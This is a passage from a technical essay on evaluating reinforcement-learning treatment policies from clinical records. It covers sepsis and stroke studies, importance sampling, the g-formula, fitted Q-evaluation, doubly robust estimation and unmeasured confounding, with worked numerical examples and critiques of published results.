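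The dose plots are a graphical form of the concordance comparison. Some months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, Gottesman and colleagues had found the same U shape for a policy that never treats anybody. With 25 treatments, softening a policy by 1% gives each of the 24 treatments it doesn't recommend a probability of about 0.0004, so a single departure from the policy reduces a patient's weight almost to zero. Softening therefore adds almost nothing to the handful of fully matching patients that Gottesman's group had counted. Komorowski and Gottesman later co-wrote the 2019 guidelines, which set out many of these cautions for clinical readers.

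Choosing the candidate policy with the highest lower confidence limit is better than choosing the one with the highest estimate, but it doesn't solve the problem when few patients have any weight. Researchers usually calculate the limit by resampling the test patients. If the few patients with large weights all happened to survive, the large-weight patients in most resamples will all be survivors too, and the interval will be narrow and close to 100. Among hundreds of candidate policies, some will probably have such a group by luck, and the selection favours them.

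In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined the doses the program recommended for individual patients over time and questioned whether its treatment plans made clinical sense. An average over thousands of patients can hide a plan that no doctor would carry out. Komorowski's group published a more detailed account of the method the same year, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. The explanation was useful to other researchers, but it could not make the estimate more reliable, because reliability depends on how many recorded courses resemble the recommended ones.

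### Sepsis evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* shows how severe the shortage of matching patients can be. Its sepsis data come from 11,482 patients and were prepared with the AI Clinician's code. They cover only the first 24 hours and exclude patients whose time series were inconsistent. The researchers split the data at random 50 times, each time training the policies on one part and evaluating them on the other. A policy's value ranges from −100 if every patient dies to 100 if every patient survives, so it converts directly into a survival rate.

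| Policy | Estimated value | Implied survival | Effective sample size (of 2,297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 86% | 2,297 |
| Commonest treatment | 74.1 | 87% | 64.1 |
| Three commonest treatments | 75.1 | 88% | 628.9 |
| Best outcome among the three commonest | 85.3 | 93% | 6.9 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 86.0 | 93% | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-network | 89.3 | 95% | 1.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 84% | 6.5 |
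| Random treatment | 97.9 | 99% | 1.6 |

On these figures, choosing doses at random would cut mortality from 14% to 1%. The estimate is absurd because its effective sample size is only 1.6. When one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that patient's outcome, and since 86% of patients survive, it will be close to 100 in most divisions of the data. The paper calls the values averages, but 97.9 must be a median, because a quarter of the random policy's estimates were 59.7 or lower. A median is little affected by the minority of divisions in which the patient with most of the weight died.

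The Q-learning policy is the most similar of these to the AI Clinician's method, since both group patients into clusters and learn a treatment for each. Its estimated improvement of seven percentage points in survival would be remarkable if true, but it is based on the equivalent of 14 patients. Only the policies restricted to common treatments have estimates based on many patients, and their estimated improvements are one or two points. Even for the most common treatment alone, the middle half of the estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the clinicians' 71.6.

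*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests whether patients had better outcomes when their treatment was closer to what a learned policy recommended, instead of estimating the policy's value. The researchers use a language model to score hospital courses from discharge summaries, and train the policy to prefer courses with high scores. For each patient, they average the distance between the recommended and actual dose levels across the four-hour steps of the stay. They then regress the patient's outcome on this average, adjusting for age, severity and several other characteristics at the start of the stay. An average distance one standard deviation larger was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death, and with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week.

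They say they used regression instead of importance sampling because they compare policies trained on different rewards, and a standard evaluation estimates a policy's value under one fixed reward. But a policy can be evaluated on a different reward from the one used to train it, so importance sampling could estimate the death rate or the number of organ-support-free days under every policy. The greater obstacle is probably that too few patients would have enough weight, as in the table above.

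A regression on distance from the policy's recommendations uses every patient, but it has the same weakness as the older dose plots because it adjusts only for how ill patients were at the start. Patients who deteriorate afterwards receive larger doses and die more often, and if the policy mostly recommends small doses, their care is also further from its recommendations. Patients whose care was far from the recommendations received much more fluid and vasopressor, and the paper takes this as a sign that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment. But the link is partly arithmetic, because when a policy recommends little, the distance from its recommendation is close to the dose itself.

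As a control, the researchers evaluate a policy that chooses doses at random, and find only weak or inconsistent associations. That result does not rule out the problem, because the distance from a random recommendation does not increase steadily with the dose and so cannot act as a substitute for how ill the patient became. For one drug with five dose levels, numbered 0 to 4, the average distance is 2.0 levels for a patient who received none, 1.2 for a patient at the middle level, and 2.0 for a patient at the top. A better control would be a policy that never treats anybody, because the distance from it is the dose level. If that distance predicted death as strongly as the distance from the learned policy, the regression would offer no evidence that the learned recommendations are good.

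## Modelling outcomes over a whole course of treatment

Importance sampling runs short of patients after a few visits because it relies on courses in which the doctor kept doing what the policy recommends. An outcome model can use many more patients because it estimates the response to each treatment at each visit from everyone who received that treatment at that visit, then combines these estimates across visits. A patient whose doctor departed from the policy in March can still supply evidence about September. However, the model has to be right, and an error about one visit carries over into the estimates for earlier visits.

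### The g-formula for two decisions

Earlier treatment changes the measurements that guide later treatment. If a patient is treated in March and again in September, the March prescription affects the September blood pressure, which in turn influences the September prescription and the eventual outcome. Ignoring the September blood pressure leaves the second treatment choice confounded, but adjusting for it as if it were a baseline measurement removes part of the first drug's effect. *gfoRmula*, which describes a software package for this problem, calls it treatment-confounder feedback and notes that conventional regression cannot adjust for it properly.

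Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, work through an invented cohort of 15,000 people who either take a drug or do not at each of two visits. Between the visits, some develop a risk factor, which we can think of as a symptom. The last two columns give the risk of a bad outcome.

| First visit | Symptom at second visit | People | Risk with drug at second visit | Risk without it |
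|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Yes | 900 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Drug | No | 3,600 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| No drug | Yes | 6,300 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| No drug | No | 4,200 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The cohort is invented, so we know that the true risk of the bad outcome is 48% for taking the drug at both visits and 66% for never taking it. The drug therefore helps, but the raw comparison makes it look harmful, because 51% of people who took it at both visits had the bad outcome, compared with 39% of those who never took it. Averaging over the symptom using its overall frequency of 48% gives a risk of 59% on either plan, which makes the drug look useless.

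The adjustment fails because the drug prevents the symptom. It occurs in 20% of people who took the drug at the first visit and 60% of those who did not, and the 48% applies to neither group. The g-formula, which James Robins developed in the 1980s, uses the frequency that follows the first treatment. For the drug at both visits this gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.48, and for no drug 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.66. Both are correct. In general, for a policy π whose first choice is a₁,

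V(π) = Σₛ Pr(S₂ = s | A₁ = a₁) × E[Y | A₁ = a₁, S₂ = s, A₂ = π(s)],

where S₂ is the state at the second visit. If patients already differ at the first visit, the analyst does the calculation for each starting state and averages the results. The formula needs the no-confounding assumption to hold at each visit in turn, among people with the same history up to that point.

The formula also covers policies that react to what has happened, because π(s) can depend on the state. For example, a policy might give everyone the drug at the first visit, then stop it in those with the symptom and continue it in the rest. The risk under this policy is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.44, which is lower than under any fixed plan in this cohort.

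### Fitted Q-evaluation

An analyst can calculate the g-formula forwards or backwards. The forward calculation requires modelling how every patient characteristic changes after each treatment. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* points out that this is hard when the characteristics include both continuous and discrete variables, because each needs its own regression and there is usually no obvious order in which to fit them.

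Working backwards from the last visit avoids modelling the characteristics at all. *Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs* (2022), which concerns trials that randomise patients again at later stages, describes the method. The analyst regresses the outcome on the full history, predicts each patient's outcome as if the last treatment had followed the policy, then uses that prediction as the outcome in a regression for the previous visit. In the cohort above, the 900 people with the symptom after taking the drug get a predicted risk of 0.60, and the 3,600 without it get 0.40. The average of the 4,500 predictions is again 0.44.

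Fitted Q-evaluation is the reinforcement-learning version of this backward calculation. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced it under that name. It works on the recorded encounters (s, a, r, s′), which consist of a state, a treatment, a reward and the next state:

1. Start with an estimate Q̂₀(s, a) that is zero everywhere.
2. For each encounter, calculate the target r + γ Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)), or r alone if it was the patient's last.
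3. Regress the targets on s and a across all encounters. The fitted function is Q̂ₖ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as many times as there are visits to evaluate, then average Q̂(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting states.

This method differs from Q-learning only in the second step, which uses the estimate for the treatment the policy would choose instead of the highest estimate. In the first section's example, A1c fell by 0.3 and the highest estimate at the next visit was 0.4, so the target was 0.7. If the policy being evaluated would choose a treatment with an estimate of 0.25, the target is 0.55.

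These steps don't require the probability that a doctor would prescribe the treatment. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (2026) uses fitted Q-evaluation because its "treatment" is a function describing a person's activity, and the usual probability ratio generally does not exist for such functions. However, the method is slow. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that each candidate policy needs its own sequence of regressions, which can take longer than learning the policy did.

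Without unmeasured confounding, backward recursion and weighting give the same value if each is applied to the full distribution of the data, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates for a two-stage treatment. In practice they differ because samples are limited and models are imperfect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the g-formula and fitted Q-evaluation can use different fitted models even when they share a recursion.

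The two recursions often differ in how much of the patient's history the model uses. *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (2024) shows that the epidemiologists' recursion simplifies to the reinforcement-learning one if the current state summarises everything relevant in that history. In the invented cohort, the symptom alone does not. Among people with the symptom who go without the drug at the second visit, the risk is 0.60 if they took it at the first visit and 0.90 if they did not. If the state recorded only the symptom, it would merge these two groups, and fitted Q-evaluation would estimate a risk of 0.474 for the policy that stops the drug when the symptom appears and 0.467 for the policy that always continues it. The true risks are 0.44 and 0.48, so the estimates would favour the worse policy. Including the earlier prescription in the state solves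 the problem here, but with real patients nobody knows how much history is enough.

The regressions can also go wrong when the state is complete and the records are unlimited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the estimates can diverge even if the model can represent the true values exactly. For example, a model of two states might always set the second state's value to twice the first's. If patients in either state move to the second state and stay there, and every reward is zero, then both true values are zero, which the model can represent. If the current estimates are w and 2w, and the records contain equal numbers of encounters in the two states, both targets are 2γw and the least-squares fit changes w to 1.2γw. With γ = 0.99, the estimate grows by about 19% with each repetition and is about 31 times its original size after 20.

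The problem arises because the targets are equal, while the model requires one value to be double the other. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that the targets calculated from any function in the model's family also belong to the family. This condition is demanding, and a more flexible model does not necessarily come closer to satisfying it. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) reviews proofs that good data coverage and a model family containing the true values are not enough without some such condition, and develops corrections whose guarantees do not depend on it. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) instead weights the regression towards the states that patients would reach under the policy. In the example, patients would spend nearly all of their time in the second state. If only that state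 counted, each repetition would multiply w by 0.99 and the estimate would shrink towards the truth. But the weights have to be estimated from the records.

### Why a policy's own Q-values are not an evaluation

Training produces an estimate Q(s, a) for each treatment, but averaging the highest estimate for each patient's starting state would usually overstate the policy's value. In the earlier example of 13 equally good regimens, picking the best prediction gave a false gain of 0.50 A1c points at a single visit. Q-learning uses each visit's maximum in the target for the visit before, so without discounting, the false gains could add up to about 2.5 points over five visits.

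The errors are largest for treatments that doctors seldom chose. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained policies on 1.3 million visits by 71,863 patients in the Singapore Diabetes Registry. Of the 13 treatment options, the most common accounted for 64% of visits and the least common for 0.01%, or about 130 visits. A policy trained with double deep Q-learning, a standard method, agreed with the doctors at only 1.5% of visits, so most of its Q-values for its own recommendations must be extrapolations. Conservative Q-learning, which agreed at 62.5%, lowers the estimates for unusual treatments during training, so its Q-values are distorted downward instead.

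Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the policy fixed and fits a new function to estimate its value, preferably on patients who were not used in training. Because it takes no maximum, its errors are no longer all in the same direction. It still has to extrapolate wherever the policy recommends something doctors rarely did, and its output doesn't show this, whereas importance sampling would show a tiny effective sample size.

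### Correcting a model with the recorded outcomes

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses weighted patients to correct them. For a single decision it is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Q̂(Xᵢ, π(Xᵢ)) + wᵢ (Yᵢ − Q̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ],

where Q̂ is the model's predicted outcome and wᵢ is the same importance weight as before, zero for discrepant patients. The second term asks how far the model missed for patients whose outcome on the recommended drug is known, and scales the answer up to everyone they represent.

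Suppose a model correctly predicts a success rate of 0.80 for the mild patients among the 1,000 on A, but predicts 0.60 for severe patients on B, whose recorded rate is 0.50. It then predicts 600 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.60 = 720 good outcomes under the policy, a gain of 0.082, which is nearly double the true gain of 0.042. The model predicted that 60 of the 100 severe patients on B would do well, and 50 did. Each of these 100 patients has a weight of 4, so the correction is 4 × (50 − 60) = −40. The mild patients need no correction, so the corrected total is 680, which is the true total.

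The weights can be wrong instead. If the model were right about severe patients but the analyst wrongly put their probability of receiving B at 0.20, the weight would be 5, the correction would be 5 × (50 − 50) = 0, and the estimate would still be 680. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the probabilities are right.

If both are wrong, the correction is 5 × (50 − 60) = −50 and the total is 670. The weight is one quarter too high, so the correction overshoots by a quarter of the model's original error of 40, leaving an error of −10. Because the two proportional errors multiply, the remaining error is very small when both are small. But if the analyst put the probability at 0.50, the weight would be 2, and the correction would remove only half of the error.

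The correction can fail in other ways. If no severe patient had received B, there would be no prediction errors to measure, and the estimate would stay at 720 with no sign that it was wrong. The correction's precision also depends on how many patients it is based on. Five more successes among the 100 severe patients on B would move the total by 20. If doctors gave B to the severe patients who were fittest in some way the records omit, the model and the weights would both be wrong for the same reason, and neither could correct the other.

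Over a course of treatment the estimator works backwards from the last visit, with V̂(s) = Q̂(s, π(s)):

DRₜ = V̂(Sₜ) + wₜ [Rₜ + γ DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(Sₜ, Aₜ)].

Fitted Q-evaluation can supply Q̂. When a doctor departs from the policy, wₜ is zero and the model's prediction is used for the rest of that patient's course, so the patient still contributes to the estimate. But the correction for a later visit is multiplied by all the weights up to that visit, so after many visits it depends on as few patients as importance sampling does.

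### Checking the weights over many steps

For one decision, an analyst can check the weights by asking whether the weighted patients resemble the whole group. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a similar check to the sepsis data that followed the AI Clinician, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour steps. They used a machine-learning model to estimate the probability of each treatment, because the sepsis studies they followed had not built one. Then they compared the weighted average of each characteristic, such as a laboratory value, between groups of patients who had received different sequences of treatments.

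On the test patients, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps, or the first four when the treatments were reduced to five doses of fluid. One reason is that the number of possible treatment sequences grows quickly. With the full set of treatments, there are 625 after two steps and 390,625 after four, so almost every patient soon has a unique sequence.

Analysts often limit extreme weights by capping them or dividing them by their sum. Spear and colleagues show that the balance check's apparent success at every step with either method is spurious. If every treatment had a probability of 0.3, a patient's weight after five steps would be 1/0.3⁵, or about 412. With a cap of 100, everyone's weight would be 100, which is the same as not weighting. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect once hardly any patients share a treatment sequence. A balance check that uses stabilised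 weights can therefore give its best results where the data are sparsest.

Spear and colleagues' main conclusion is that sepsis studies either suffer from confounding or badly estimated probabilities, or are too long for existing checks. This is hard to interpret because their check assumes that correct weights would make patients on different treatment sequences alike at every step, which is true only at the first step. In the cohort of 15,000, the drug prevents the symptom, so even correct weights would leave the symptom in 20% of people who took the drug at the first visit and 60% of those who did not. Some of the imbalance at later steps may therefore be the effect of earlier treatment. A better check would compare patients who had the same earlier treatments and then received different ones. They also describe balance as a test for hidden confounding, but correct probabilities given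 the recorded characteristics will balance those characteristics even if the records omit a confounder.

### A stroke registry and a gain that disappeared

A large South Korean study shows how these methods behave on real records when the estimated gain is small. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used data on 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals with ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main reward was based on disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by six and reversed its sign, so each extra point of disability lowers the reward by 0.167, and added a penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery.

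Rhee trained the policies with conservative Q-learning and scored them with fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling was unusable because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, about 94 people, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

The first policy's estimated gain over the doctors was 0.0069 (p = 0.048), equal to one patient in 24 improving by one point. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability and risk of deterioration from other recorded facts, subtracted the predictions from the rewards, and repeated the analysis. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

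| Reward used for training and scoring | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Disability, with penalty for deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Disability minus prediction | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Disability minus prediction, with penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Disability and penalty, each minus prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
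| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| Disability at one year minus prediction | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

Across about 450 training runs, the policies' own Q-values gave estimated gains 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The upper end of that range is not very informative, because dividing by a gain close to zero produces an enormous ratio, but even a fivefold difference is enough to make a trivial improvement look publishable.

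Rhee attributes the vanishing gain to "reward-embedded confounding". Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and end up more disabled, so a reward based on disability partly measures how ill the patient was to begin with, and this appears in the evaluation as a false benefit of the policy.

That cannot be the whole explanation. If the reward is Y − f(X₀) instead of Y, where f(X₀) is any function of facts known before treatment starts, the policy's value and the doctors' value both fall by E[f(X₀)], because the patients are the same. The gap between them does not change. In the group of 1,000, an analyst could subtract the doctors' average result for mild patients, 0.78, from each mild patient's outcome, and their average for severe patients, 0.425, from each severe patient's. The doctors' value would fall from 0.638 to 0 and the policy's from 0.680 to 0.042, so the gain would still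 be 0.042. For a fixed policy and an exact evaluation, including initial severity in the reward does not affect the gain.

So something else changed, and part of it was the reward. The version with the prediction subtracted also dropped the death penalty and the recovery bonus, so it measured a different outcome. The prediction may also have used facts not known before treatment. Rhee describes the prediction's 743 inputs as baseline features, but the list appears to include disability scores at discharge and length of stay, which were removed from the policy's inputs because they come after the decision. Subtracting a prediction based on them could remove a real effect of the acute treatment.

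The policy changed too, since Rhee trained a new one for each reward. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% when the prediction was subtracted. Importance weights depend on the policy and the doctors but not on the reward, so the new policy must have been different, and it was probably closer to the doctors' practice. With exact training, the subtraction alone would not have changed the policy, because taking the same amount off every treatment's value leaves their ranking unchanged. The change must have come from training error or from the dropped reward terms.

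The published results do not show exactly how much of the fall comes from retraining and how much from error in the evaluation, because Rhee does not score one fixed policy under both rewards. Doing so would settle the question with little extra work. The fourth and fifth rows of the table do give an idea of how large the errors are. They differ only in that the fifth also subtracts predicted deterioration from the penalty. In theory this should change nothing, yet the gain moved by 0.0090. Rhee reports a p-value of 0.279 for this change, so it could well be chance. If so, retraining and fitting error together can move the estimate by more than the original gain of +0.0069, which the study set out to explain.

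In the other comparison, Rhee fitted separate outcome models for patients who did and did not receive a statin, and compared their predictions. The estimated benefit was 0.0355 with the ordinary outcome and 0.0088 after subtracting the prediction, a fall of 75%. This comparison had no policy to retrain and no reward term to drop, so estimation error alone can cause a fall as large as the one in the main analysis. The figures need some caution, because 0.0355 on the reward scale would be 0.21 points of disability, but another appendix reports a benefit of only 0.006 points for the same patients and the same kind of model. Rhee does not explain the difference.

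Part of the diagnosis may still be right, because there is a plausible mechanism for it. About 90% of patients received a statin, so all the evidence about going without one comes from the remaining 4,403. Models fitted to limited data pull their predictions towards the average of the patients in that data. If the untreated patients were sicker, the model fitted to them will predict outcomes that are too poor for everyone else, and some of the difference in severity will look like a benefit of treatment. Subtracting a good prediction first leaves less of the effect of severity for the models to get wrong. On this account, the bias is ordinary confounding by recorded facts that the regression didn't fully adjust for, and the reward only made that adjustment harder.

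Under the first reward, the doubly robust estimate of the gain differed from that of fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the estimated gain. After subtraction the two differed by 0.007. Rhee counts this as agreement because it is below a threshold of 0.02, but it is still twice the estimated gain of 0.0033. Because the weight falls on so few patients, the check cannot show which of the two estimates is wrong.

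The p-values are also too small because they were computed as if the 15 estimates were independent, although these come from splitting the same patients five ways with three random seeds. The usual correction for overlapping training data, due to Nadeau and Bengio, would make the standard errors about 2.2 times as large, whereas Rhee's version adds only 12%. With the larger correction, the p-values would be about 0.34 for the first gain and 0.04 for the second.

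Rhee is right that the original gain is not evidence of a better policy, but the estimate of +0.0025 does not rule out a gain, since its interval includes +0.0069. We can also learn little from the study about long courses of treatment, because 98.3% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, which makes it close to a single-decision problem.

### Testing a policy on simulated patients

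The g-formula can be computed forwards by simulation. The analyst models how patients change after each treatment, simulates patients treated according to the policy, and averages their outcomes. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that with linear functions this approach is equivalent to fitted Q-evaluation, so its backward regressions contain an implicit model of how patients change.

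Recent simulators are neural networks trained on intensive-care records. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, trained one on 20,092 stays to predict how a sepsis patient's condition will respond to a dose of fluids and vasopressors. Language models can consult it before recommending a dose. Wu and colleagues scored the recommendations on recorded patients, using a doubly robust estimator and two forms of importance sampling. They compared each of three unaided language models with the same model given the simulator, and with the same model given both the simulator and clinical guidance. In four of these six comparisons, the three estimators disagreed about whether the policy had improved. For Gemini-3-Flash, access to the simulator lowered the doubly robust score from 8.17 to 4.05 but raised one of the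 importance-sampling scores from 9.09 to 10.01.

*EHR-MPC* (Pickard, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates policies inside the simulator. Its "digital twin" is a network of the kind used for language, trained on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system. The network treats each measurement, drug and transfer as a token and predicts the next one. To simulate a treatment, the researchers insert its token into the patient's record and let the network generate the following 24 hours. The EHR-MPC program tries several treatments this way, gives the one with the best simulated result, and repeats the process when new data arrive.

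On recorded sepsis patients, importance sampling gave EHR-MPC and a Q-learning policy similar values, with overlapping intervals, and both were higher than the clinicians'. On simulated patients, EHR-MPC did consistently better than Q-learning, as expected, because it chose its treatments using the simulator that then scored them. Pickard and colleagues tested whether this explained the advantage by planning with a version of the network saved 40% of the way through training and scoring with a later one. EHR-MPC kept most of its advantage, and they conclude that it was not merely exploiting a shared model. But both versions are the same network trained on the same records, so they will share any errors learned from them.

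The network can accurately predict what usually follows a treatment without having learned what the treatment causes. In another, more direct test, the researchers inserted between 1 and 20 doses of a drug into the records of very ill patients and recorded the predicted risk of death. For steroids, the risk stayed between 0.31 and 0.41 up to 12 doses, then fell to 0.12 at 20. Pickard and colleagues describe this as a consistent decrease, but it occurs mostly at doses far beyond ordinary practice, where the records offer the least support. If steroids cut deaths by two thirds, their use would not still be in dispute after more than 60 randomised trials. When its goal is to reduce deaths, EHR-MPC recommends more steroids than clinicians give. Pickard and colleagues count this in its favour because trial evidence suggests that steroids probably help, but a planner will recommend steroids in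 any simulator that exaggerates their benefit, and will score well in that simulator for doing so.

For vasopressors, the predicted risk of death rose from 0.49 with one dose to 0.73 with ten. Vasopressors might do harm at high doses, but doctors also give more of them to patients who are dying. A network trained to predict the next entry in a record will learn that pattern as readily as it learns any effect of the drug.

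## Confounding by reasons the record does not hold

A doctor who thinks a patient looks weak, or who hears that nobody at home can help with injections, may choose a different drug without writing down why. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, which medical records rarely contain as data. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so a second illness that complicates treatment may also be missing. If an unrecorded reason for choosing a treatment also affects the outcome, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails.

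### A hidden difference among the severe patients

In the group of 1,000 patients, severity was the only thing that affected both the choice of drug and the outcome. Now suppose the 400 severe patients also differ in a way that doctors can see but the record omits: 200 are robust and 200 are frail. On either drug, 55% of the robust patients and 30% of the frail ones do well. Drug B is harder to take, so doctors give it to 80 of the robust patients and 20 of the frail ones.

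| Severe patients | On A | Did well on A | On B | Did well on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 120 | 66 | 80 | 44 |
| Frail | 180 | 54 | 20 | 6 |
| What the record shows | 300 | 120 | 100 | 50 |

The counts in the bottom row are the same as before, but B now has no effect on severe patients. If the 300 discrepant severe patients had taken B, 120 of them would have done well, as on A, not 150. Only the 12 extra good outcomes among mild patients remain, so the policy's true gain is 0.012, while the estimate is still 0.042.

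Matching, weighting and outcome models all make this error, because they take the 50% success rate of the severe patients on B as the rate to expect for the other severe patients. The usual check on the weights does not detect it, because the 100 severe patients on B still represent 400 after weighting. But those 400 consist of 320 robust patients and 80 frail ones, when there are 200 of each. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the estimate would still be wrong but look more certain, because the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0.031 to 0.053 and exclude the true value.

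Hidden confounding can also make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose doctors had given B to 80 frail patients and 20 robust ones. The recorded counts would be consistent with success rates on B of 70% for robust patients and 45% for frail ones, compared with 50% and 25% on A. The policy's true gain would be 0.072, but the estimate would still be 0.042.

### Switches off insulin

Much of the disagreement in the two diabetes studies that used neighbours concerns insulin, and patients on insulin are especially likely to differ from others in ways the record omits. In Boston, the algorithm of Bertsimas and colleagues disagreed with the doctors at 15,323 visits, and at 7,564 of them it recommended switching the patient off insulin. In New York, the glucose policy most often disagreed with clinicians by recommending metformin where they had prescribed insulin alone, which happened at 1,167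 encounters. Zheng and colleagues estimate that A1c would have been 1.22 points lower on metformin at these encounters. They make up 7.5% of the discrepant encounters but about 30% of the total estimated gain (1,167 × 1.22 = 1,424 points, out of 15,578 × 0.30 = 4,673). Without them, the average gain falls from 0.30 points to about 0.23.

Metformin's apparent 1.22-point advantage over insulin in lowering A1c is more likely due to a difference between the patients than to the drugs themselves. Doctors can keep raising a dose of insulin until glucose falls, whereas metformin's effect is limited. In type 2 diabetes the pancreas gradually loses its ability to make insulin, and doctors usually prescribe insulin after other drugs have stopped being enough. Suppose two patients both have a recorded A1c of 8.5%, one on insulin and the other on metformin. The first might be at 11% without the injections,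 while the second still makes enough insulin for metformin to work. The second patient's later results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the first switched to metformin.

The New York record could have captured some of this difference, but the policy's inputs include only the past six months of prescriptions. A patient for whom metformin failed three years ago looks the same as one who never tried it. The inputs also include the number of days since the patient's first encounter, which understates how long anyone diagnosed elsewhere has been ill. Kidney disease, a reason to avoid metformin, shows up in the creatinine reading. But creatinine is one of many measurements in the distance between patients, so the nearest neighbours on metformin may have healthier kidneys.

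Part of the gain could still be real. Some patients skip injections or take too little insulin, and they may do better on tablets that they actually take. But the study compares drug classes, not doses, and Zheng's group lists unobserved adherence as a limitation, so the data cannot separate these patients from those who need insulin.

The blood-pressure policy has a similar problem. Its most common disagreement with clinicians, at 1,010 encounters, was to recommend a beta-blocker where they had prescribed an ACE inhibitor, which was estimated to lower systolic pressure by a further 6.78 mmHg. These encounters are 5% of the policy's disagreements but account for 58% of its estimated gain. Randomised trials have found that the main classes of blood-pressure drug lower pressure by similar amounts, so a gap of nearly 7 mmHg is hard to believe. Doctors often prescribe beta-blockers for heart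 disease or an irregular heartbeat, sometimes to people whose blood pressure was never high, and the listed inputs don't include heart diagnoses. The policies also tended to prescribe fewer drugs than clinicians did. As in the hypertension study by Hu and colleagues, this may be because patients on fewer drugs have milder disease than their records suggest.

In the glucose study, severity was the characteristic most strongly associated with disagreement. Average A1c was 8.11% in the discrepant encounters and 7.51% in the concordant ones. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since doctors have more options to weigh when a patient's A1c is high. But hidden confounding also produces disagreement. If doctors give a stronger drug to patients who are sicker than their records show, outcomes on that drug look poor, and the learned policy will tend to recommend something else for those patients.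 They are then overrepresented among the discrepant cases. In the group of 1,000, when doctors give B mainly to robust patients, 60% of the discrepant severe patients are frail, compared with 20% of the concordant severe patients.

Programs that generate whole patient histories learn these associations too. *FlatASCEND* (2026) tests whether simulated drugs change laboratory values in the expected direction in a model trained on clinical records. Simulated insulin raised glucose, because doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is high. The simulated effect of steroids in sepsis was also in the wrong direction, because sicker patients are more likely to receive them. *FlatASCEND* calls the insulin result irreducible confounding, which may be too strong. Glucose is usually in the record, so adjusting for it should remove part of the error, though not the part due to unrecorded reasons.

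The same tests include statins, which lower cholesterol and were assumed to have no effect on glucose, so any estimated effect would be a sign of confounding. The model estimated a small rise in glucose (p = 0.002). Such a check can reveal confounding that comparisons of recorded characteristics would miss, but it depends on knowing that the true effect is zero. Statins are a doubtful choice because randomised trials have found that they raise blood glucose slightly.

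### Setting a limit on the hidden factor

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden factors with a limit on how strongly such factors could have influenced the doctors' treatment choices. The estimate then becomes a range. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) describes the approach as finding the policy's value under the worst confounding that the limit allows. It traces the most widely used version, the marginal sensitivity model, to Tan (2006).

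Let b(a | x) be the proportion of patients with record x who received treatment a, and b(a | x, u) the probability for those who also have the hidden characteristic u. The model requires that

1/Γ ≤ [b(a | x, u) / (1 − b(a | x, u))] ÷ [b(a | x) / (1 − b(a | x))] ≤ Γ.

The hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. If Γ = 1, it has no effect on those odds and the usual estimate is unchanged.

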